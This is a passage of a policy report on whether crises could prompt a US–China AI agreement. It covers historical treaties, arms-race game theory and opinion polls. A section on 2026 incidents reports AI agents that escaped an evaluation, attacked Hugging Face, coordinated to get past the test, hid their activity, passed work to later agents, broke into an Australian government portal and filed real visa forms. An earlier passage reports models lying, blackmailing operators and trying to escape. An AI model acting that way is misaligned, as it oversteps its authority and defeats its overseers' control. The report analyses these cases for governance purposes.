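| Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial test ban |
| *Torrey Canyon*, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty, after long delays |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding regulations |
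| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary guidelines |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Late treaty without the US |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding standards |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Declaration |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No binding limits |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No binding limits |
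| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Treaty not yet open for signature |

Political alignment best distinguishes the crises that produced binding agreements from those that did not. It was present in five of the six that did and only one of the seven that did not. In that one, the collapse of Lehman Brothers, financial regulators preferred common standards to a treaty. Having an existing institution distinguishes the groups poorly, since four crises in each group had one. The IAEA existed before all three nuclear accidents. Institutions seem to affect how quickly governments agree more than whether they agree.

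Alignment is also the hardest condition to score in advance. In September 1985, an analyst who relied on the State Department would have scored alignment on the proposed nuclear assistance convention as "No". Chernobyl changed that within weeks, so the shock itself can produce alignment. Cross-border harm is easier to observe and may help produce alignment. All six successes involved cross-border harm, but so did four of the other seven cases.

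Thirteen cases are too few to prove much. If the six "Yes" scores for alignment had fallen at random, at least five would have landed on the successes in 43 of 1,716 possible arrangements, or about one in 40. But alignment fits the outcomes best of the five conditions, and the chance that at least one of the five would fit this well by luck could be as high as one in eight. Even that estimate holds only if the cases are independent and the scores unbiased. At least two of the cases are connected, because Chernobyl's negotiators used guidelines that Three Mile Island had helped to prompt.

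A few cases can still disprove a general claim. The *Titanic* shows that governments can agree without an existing international body, and WannaCry shows that harm in many countries is not enough to produce an agreement. But the table cannot show how likely the next crisis is to lead to a treaty.

### The crises and treaties that the lists leave out

Studies of how crises lead to treaties often start from well-known treaties and work backwards, which creates selection bias. Suppose that 100 crises occur, 80 of them in fields with an international institution. Eight of those 80 lead to treaties, as do two of the other 20, so the rate is one in ten with or without an institution. A study of only the ten that led to treaties would find an institution in 80 per cent of cases and might wrongly conclude that institutions make treaties more likely.

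Nobody knows how many crises produced no binding agreement. GAO counted 151 significant or potentially significant safety incidents at reactors outside the United States between 1971 and 1985. Most people never heard of them, and none led to a global treaty. Bhopal and Fukushima also produced no binding agreement, but they are famous, so including them only partly corrects the bias toward crises that did produce one.

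Lists of crises also leave out treaties that were signed without a disaster to prompt them. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and lets each of those states inspect any station there at any time. The superpowers accepted these inspections because they had no weapons in Antarctica to hide, even though their test-ban talks were stuck on inspections at the time. In 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had stationed any there.

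The superpowers gave up little under either treaty because both restricted things that neither side had yet done. A ban on an AI capability that nobody has built might also require little sacrifice, provided that neither government expects to need it. Limits on systems that companies already sell and armies already use would be more like the Swiss proposal for old reactors.

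## Technology shocks that sped up arms races

Some events that showed what a new technology could do have frightened governments into building more of it. The bombing of Hiroshima, the first Soviet nuclear test and the launch of Sputnik each made the United States and the Soviet Union compete harder. Political scientists explain this partly by the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own protection makes its rivals feel less safe, so they arm too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike, as they often do with AI.

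### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. Governments also took up international control of atomic energy unusually quickly. The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and on 14 June its American member, Bernard Baruch, told it to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

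Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, before the controls were in place, and it wanted to keep its veto over enforcement.

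Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Soviet scientists would have to stop while the Americans still had bombs under Baruch's plan, whereas the Americans would have to disarm under the Soviet plan before anyone could be sure that Soviet scientists had stopped. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that Washington saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe and was rapidly demobilising its own.

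The commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December (newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

American tactics may have made the Baruch Plan more likely to fail. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that even Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked Washington's inflexibility. But a softer plan would still have needed inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, writes that Moscow would not agree to strict monitoring. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the episode that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology is dangerous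 enough, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

Hiroshima suggests that preparation and a vivid disaster are not always enough to bring about international cooperation. Within a year of the bombing, diplomats had a forum and a detailed proposal for controlling atomic energy, and nobody doubted what had destroyed the city. But only the United States had the bomb, so the Soviet Union had a strong reason to get one before discussing limits.

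### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* argues that the test effectively closed the window for a central atomic authority.

It also strengthened the case for a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no fixed upper limit on its power. In October a committee of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build one. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted President Harry Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard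 that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would go ahead.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion, and in 1955 it tested a full hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, because it could have caught up soon after any Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. They may both be right, since waiting might have carried little risk for the United States and still not have stopped the Soviet programme.

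### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education, especially in science and languages. The National Science Foundation's budget roughly tripled by 1959.

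American politicians also began to warn of a "missile gap". President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of U-2 spy plane photographs that he could not publish. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missile launchers, and the true number was smaller. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

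Sputnik helped arms control in two ways, though neither slowed the missile programmes of the following decade. Eisenhower brought more scientists into the White House, and they supported the 1958 technical talks on a test ban. The satellite also passed over many countries without serious protest, which set a precedent for the spy satellites that later verified compliance with SALT.

### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

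On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. R1 showed that American chip export controls had not kept Chinese developers far behind.

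The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The next day the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics* disputes the Sputnik comparison because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware and had matched but not surpassed American models.

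The policies that followed were competitive. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. In April Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision in July. That month the White House also published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*.

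DeepSeek probably reinforced this approach more than it caused it. Trump acted before the market panic. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety the day R1 came out, and the next day he announced Stargate, a private data-centre project worth up to $500 billion.

### Why a greater disaster might not slow the race

In these cases governments reacted to a rival's strength. The economist David Tan argues that evidence of shared danger may not restrain them either. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models two players who can each deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth *V* if it works safely, which has probability π. If it fails, each player suffers a loss *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected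 payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the size of the disaster no longer affects the choice. The condition becomes (1 − 2*S*)π*V* > *I*, or *V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π] when *S* is below one-half.

As an illustration, suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI is worth 100, the chance of safe deployment is 80 per cent and the leader's cost is 40.

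| Loss from disaster (*D*) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Value of AGI at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 500 | −60 | −100 | 40 | 175 |
| 1,000 | −160 | −200 | 40 | 300 |

Leading pays 40 more than following in every row, even when both payoffs are negative. With these numbers, a player wants to be first whenever AGI is worth more than 50. If *D* is 500, deployment has a negative expected value until AGI is worth 175. Tan calls the range between 50 and 175 the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 300, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

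A warning shot that only raises the players' estimate of *D* therefore doesn't change the race, unless each player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, in which case it speeds the race up. Suppose a government gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 60 per cent. With *D* at 500, its expected payoff is −60 if it leads and −200 if it follows, so leading is better by 140. If a warning shot raises *D* to 1,000, leading is better by 240. Both governments can believe that their own AGI is safer, and an accident in a rival's laboratory would encourage that belief.

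Tan cites the US–China race as support, since it accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

### What would reverse the result

Tan's calculation compares leading with following, and someone deploys in both cases. If neither player deploys, each gets zero, which is better than −60. The same cancellation occurs in the payoff table at the start of this report, but only in the column where the rival races. If the rival does not race, the player who races creates the danger.

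Adding mutual restraint to the example changes the answer. With *D* at 500, racing against a restrained rival scores −60, while mutual restraint scores zero. If both race with an even chance of being first, each expects −80, while holding back alone scores −100. A player that holds back gains 60 if its rival does the same and loses 20 if the rival races. Holding back is the better choice if the player thinks its rival is more than 25 per cent likely to do so too. A warning shot makes restraint easier in this version of the example, because at *D* = 1,000 the gain rises to 160 and the possible loss is still 20, so a probability above 11 per cent is enough.

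Abraham and colleagues similarly find that, in their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared harm from accelerating exceeds the expected benefit of a better chance of coming first, though mutual racing is stable too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be for restraint to be stable. The threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal in size.

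*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a "trust dilemma", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, whereas his own model starts with the rival already accelerating. His reply seems right for the last days before a deployment that nobody expects to prevent, but it is less convincing for the years beforehand, when governments can still change what they expect of each other.

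The decision to lead also depends on how much the follower would lose and on the chance of success. In the example with *D* at 500, the leader would do better to wait if the follower suffered less than 60 per cent of the leader's loss. An AI accident that mainly damaged the country responsible could therefore deter deployment. A warning shot could also lower π, the chance of success. If both governments came to believe that π was 30 per cent, the expected prize of 30 would be less than the cost of 40, and neither would want to lead.

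The winner-take-all assumption is also doubtful if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, as Fearon expects. One reason he gives, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is that no one could test a disarming strike in the real world. In the example, neither player would want to lead if the follower could count on more than a quarter of the prize. Tan proposes a treaty to share the gains, along with a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. But a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival could also break its promise to share.

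Tan expects verification to help while both countries are far from AGI. When they are close, a country that learns its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that powerful new weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike make rivalry worse, while accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

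### How governments read a shock

Hiroshima and Sputnik were technical successes that showed other governments that the advantage was real and that a rival had gained it first. Chernobyl and the Castle Bravo test, which went badly out of control, were failures that showed that even a technology's owner could not be sure of containing the danger. In Tan's terms, a success raises *V*, while a failure raises *D* and may lower π.

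How countries respond to a shock also depends on whether they can act alone. After Sputnik, the United States could pay for rockets and science teachers without Soviet cooperation, whereas after Chernobyl, Sweden needed an agreement with other countries to guarantee that it would be warned of the next foreign accident.

AI shocks are likely to be ambiguous. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into foreign computers, it would be a safety failure, but it would also demonstrate a formidable cyberweapon. For much the same reason, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that fear of AI will lead to a treaty. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that governments convinced enough of AGI's power to take its risks seriously would also see that if they fell months behind, they might never catch up.

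His argument is strongest when leaders learn about the danger and the prize from the same event. They would be more likely to see a common danger if an accident harmed both countries, neither could blame it on the other's lower standards, and it came from a flaw that engineers on both sides recognised in their own systems.

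## Which AI incidents could move governments

An AI incident is more likely to lead to an agreement if governments see it as a shared danger rather than a rival's success. The table sorts possible triggers into six kinds. For each, it rates how likely a serious case is by the end of 2028, whether it would come while governments could still restrain AI development, how visible it would be, how easily investigators could trace it to AI, and how much harm would cross borders. The last column gives the most demanding step on the ladder of agreements that the United States and China could plausibly accept in response. The ratings are rough judgements.

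| Trigger | Likelihood | Timeliness | Visibility | Attribution | Cross-border harm | Most demanding plausible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming test results | Has happened | High | Low | High | None | Testing rules |
| Sudden jump in capability | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low at first | Incident channel |
| AI system acting outside its authority | Has happened | Medium | Medium | High if records survive | Medium | Duty to notify |
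| Mass harm through misuse | Medium | Medium | High | Low for a pandemic, medium for a cyberattack | High | Red line on one kind of misuse |
| Military near-miss | Low to medium | Medium | Low for the public, high for leaders | Medium | High | Red line on military use |
| Economic disruption | High | High | High if sudden | Low | Medium | None |

### How the six triggers differ

Developers and researchers publish alarming test results. In these tests, models have lied to their developers, tried to blackmail their operators and tried to escape the servers they were running on. Such results come early and plainly involve AI, but they injure nobody, and sceptics can blame the artificial conditions of the test. The results could help governments agree on common testing rules, since two governments can compare methods without admitting to an accident.

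A jump in AI capability alarms officials about both attack and defence. In spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering how to handle models like Claude Mythos Preview, which had raised fears of cyberattacks. A draft executive order of 22 May gave the government 90 days to review such models before release. Trump put off signing it after industry objections, and the order he signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to PPC Land. The review was voluntary, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes it as continuing the Biden administration's voluntary approach of 2023. The order also gave federal agencies 30 or 60 days to start strengthening their cyber defences, and the United States could take all these steps without China.

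The incidents of 2026 mostly involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. If an agent breaks into computers in another country without instructions, the governments of both countries have a reason to want a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such a break-in would be a likely trigger for notification between Washington and Beijing. He added that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

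A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would be the deadliest trigger and perhaps the hardest to attribute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen might not carry any trace of AI's role in its design. The company running the model might have records, but a careful attacker would run a model on their own computers. Governments might also respond by using more AI, for example to develop vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

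A cyberattack's effect on public opinion depends more on how much it disrupts daily life than on how technically skilled it is. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but the attack left little impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the operator shut it down and drivers queued for petrol.

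Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. In November 2026, a series of computer failures halted American air travel and interrupted some banking services while two senators were warning about AI-enabled attacks. The top US homeland security official blamed ageing computer systems, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

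A military near-miss could frighten the US and Chinese governments at once, as the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. But both governments would probably classify the details, which would make it hard for a US president to persuade senators who had not seen the evidence to approve a treaty.

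Job losses or a market crash might anger more voters than any other trigger. But economists would argue for years about how much of the damage AI caused, and each government could respond alone with taxes, benefits or labour law. A country that limited AI to protect jobs would also fear losing business to one that did not.

None of these triggers seems likely to lead directly to limits on training. The most likely to do so would be an escaped AI system that did serious harm in both the United States and China.

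### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published technical reports on the attack (Forlini, 2026).

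METR, one of the two organisations, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board while trying to work out how to get past the evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents took control of sensitive systems at both companies and handed their work to two later generations of agents, which operated undetected for weeks. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

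Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, with some breaches as early as April. On 25 September OpenAI acknowledged that its models might have targeted government websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). A week later, Euronews reported that AI agents had tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites (Euronews, 2026, *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government websites*).

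During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines, and the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It gained enough access to write files to the server. Australian officials have found no evidence that it reached patient records, which are on a separate system. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later, and Stone counts another 30 days of delay after that.

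In October Anthropic disclosed two stranger cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the first, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. In the second case, another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

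These incidents are easy to attribute because the developers identified their own systems. But they lack most of the features that led governments to act after Chernobyl. Nobody is known to have died, and the victims named so far are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Companies, officials and the public also learned of the same event weeks apart, which weakened the shock.

The incident with the clearest Chinese connection did not suggest a shared danger either. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that Qwen, a Chinese model, had tried during testing to connect to a server in China without authorisation. The two senators listed this among their examples of growing cyber threats.

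The 2026 incidents are more comparable to Three Mile Island than to Chernobyl. Three Mile Island also led mostly to domestic rules, but the guidelines it prompted helped negotiators after Chernobyl. A modest response to the 2026 incidents could therefore still matter later.

### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused most training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. These pauses delayed the companies' work, but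 each company decided for itself when to stop and resume.

The White House was slower to react. In mid-September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump told a technology conference that fears about AI were "all a hoax", as IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. Trump calls it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

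According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal control teams, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. On 3 December they agreed dates with the administration, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to have the internal teams and external auditors in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim for the independent committees to meet by then. The accord gives no government the power to act if an auditor hired by a company finds serious problems.

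On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated". The task force's first official meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

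The next day three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked or sabotaged the model. It would cover the visa applications, even though no hacker was involved and no system was damaged. The agencies also want developers to record near-misses. A treaty on notification would need such definitions, so American officials have now drafted part of what it would require.

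By November the administration was relying more on incentives. On the 12th, members of the task force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Hoefer explains that other developers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer can also learn what the company knew and when. Limiting liability could therefore bring more incidents to light but also weaken a company's reason to prevent them.

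### What the incidents caused

The table groups the main responses by how closely they seem linked to the breaches, since not everything that followed the incidents can be credited to them.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary review of frontier models | None, since it came before the first disclosure |
| August and September | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Direct |
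| 29 September | White House accord | Probably strong |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Weak |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Strong |
| 16 October | Voluntary practices for control incidents | Direct |
| 5 November | Justice Department announces its own AI task force | Weak |
| 12 November | Recommendation to limit liability | Direct |

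Neither the FTC's inquiry nor the Justice Department's task force depended on an AI system acting without instructions. The FTC, which protects consumers, had opened its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The task force deals mainly with misuse by criminals and foreign states, and it absorbed an AI task force announced in January, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

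The link is stronger for the Super Intelligence Force. Shorouk News reports that Trump formed it when public concern after a series of breaches had grown too great for the administration to ignore. But Trump was still using the word "hoax" after the July attack and the August reports. His position changed in late September, when more disclosures about government websites coincided with company leaders' calls for a coordinated slowdown. The incidents probably explain why he acted then, but the form of the accord owes more to an existing preference for voluntary measures. The US–China incident channel agreed that month is harder to attribute to the incidents, because relations between Trump and Xi were improving for other reasons.

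No country accepted a new international obligation because of the breaches. Even within the United States, the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting rules by mid-November.

### Why repeated small incidents may not add up

People adjust to gradual change. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) used more than two billion Twitter posts to study when Americans commented on unusual weather. It estimated that people judge what temperatures are normal by the weather of only two to eight years earlier. The period could be shorter for AI, since the technology changes faster than the climate. An AI agent that submits a government form by mistake is news in 2026 but may seem ordinary by 2028.

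Presenting the evidence differently can partly offset this. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), people who saw a chart of whether a town's lake had frozen each year thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw a chart of its winter temperatures did. A yearly count of control incidents above a fixed level of severity might have a similar effect, and the federal definitions make such a count easier to produce.

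Companies also have reasons to present each event as isolated. OpenAI titled its first notice "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which suggested a problem that the two companies could fix with a better evaluation. Five weeks later it called the same attack a "warning shot" for "us and for the world". Both descriptions are defensible, but only the second implies that governments should act.

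News coverage can have the same effect without any help from companies. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers who saw television reports about individual poor people tended to hold them responsible for their poverty. Reports on poverty as a general condition led more viewers to blame society or the government. Separate stories about a visa form, a police tip and a health portal may likewise lead readers to blame each incident on a careless test.

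Dependence is the hardest of these problems to solve with better communication. Suppose three incidents over three years raise the loss a government expects from AI from 10 to 12 and then 14. Over the same period, banks, hospitals and armed forces adopt more AI, so the expected loss from halting its development rises from 15 to 20 and then 25. The case for a halt has weakened even though the evidence of danger has grown. Responses to incidents can add to this dependence. The two senators asked the White House for faster deployment of AI-powered defences, which would make the country safer from attacks but more dependent on AI.

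Small incidents can still accumulate. In 2026, a series of breaches, not just the July attack, preceded the change in Washington. That fits the research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, in which policy windows tended to open after repeated experience.

### Whether an adequate warning will come in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt frontier AI development, think a clear warning may never come. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bases much of its case on the claim that an AI system weak enough to stop makes clumsy mistakes that people dismiss, while one capable of taking over would not reveal itself while people could still respond. It also argues that harm does not grow in proportion to capability, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a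 tenth of the planet.

They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Even an honest investigation might teach little, because AI developers, in this account, usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft.

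A survey of forecasters suggests that some sceptics would be hard to persuade. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked sceptical forecasters how various events would change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. A series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised it only from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent. Governments can regulate AI without expecting it to cause extinction, however, and 100,000 deaths would be reason enough for many voters to support regulation.

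The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that several warnings have already come. They described the reaction to earlier signs as "a collective shrug", but that description no longer fits. After the 2026 breaches, developers stopped some of their own work, and a president who had dismissed the danger set up a task force to deal with it. The agents in the July attack had coordinated on a large scale and tried to conceal their activity, behavior that researchers had previously discussed mainly as a future risk.

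But much of the official response treated the breaches as a cybersecurity problem. At its November meeting, the task force discussed how to get banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks, although it also discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares were too pessimistic about whether governments would react, but so far they have been largely right that the reaction would not address the race to build more capable systems.

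Hoping for a stronger warning is open to an ethical objection. The people harmed would not have agreed to serve as a lesson, and nobody can ensure that a disaster stays small enough to recover from. The hope could also tempt people to exaggerate minor incidents or keep quiet about a flaw they could help fix. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe". Governments could instead agree in advance which test results or near-misses would oblige them to act, so that they would not have to wait until people were harmed.

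## Shifts in expert, industry and public opinion

Opinion could push governments towards an AI treaty in four main ways. Experts can persuade officials, voters can reward or punish leaders, companies can drop their opposition, and employees can press their companies to do so. Earlier treaties provide some evidence for the influence of experts, companies and voters. The Montreal Protocol owed much to scientists and to DuPont's change of position, and public fear of fallout helped keep a nuclear test ban under discussion. Employees have had no comparable success, although they may have more influence in AI than in most industries because leading researchers are hard to replace.

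### How many Americans want to slow down

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and the breaches of summer 2026 do not seem to have changed the proportion much. In February, 63 per cent of adults said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October. The polls are not quite comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave Pew a view, 75 per cent said "too quickly", so the comparison gives no sign of rising alarm.

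Support for limits depends partly on the alternatives pollsters offer. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a Fox News poll that offered a choice between caution and speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) described a question that stated the possible downsides of caution. Two other polls come from advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and the AI Policy Institute published *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the days just after several chief executives called for a slowdown.

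| Poll | Sample | Question or choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Strong regulation, as for medicines, or self-regulation by industry | Three-quarters want strong regulation |
| Balara, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
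| Change Research, April 2026 | Voters | Stricter rules, even if the US might lose its lead | Majority in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safeguards, an outright ban or no restrictions | Majority for safeguards |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to slow AI down or stop it | Slow down; very few would stop it |
| Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | Government aims that are "extremely" or "very" important | About 8 in 10 for human control, a little under half for competing with China |

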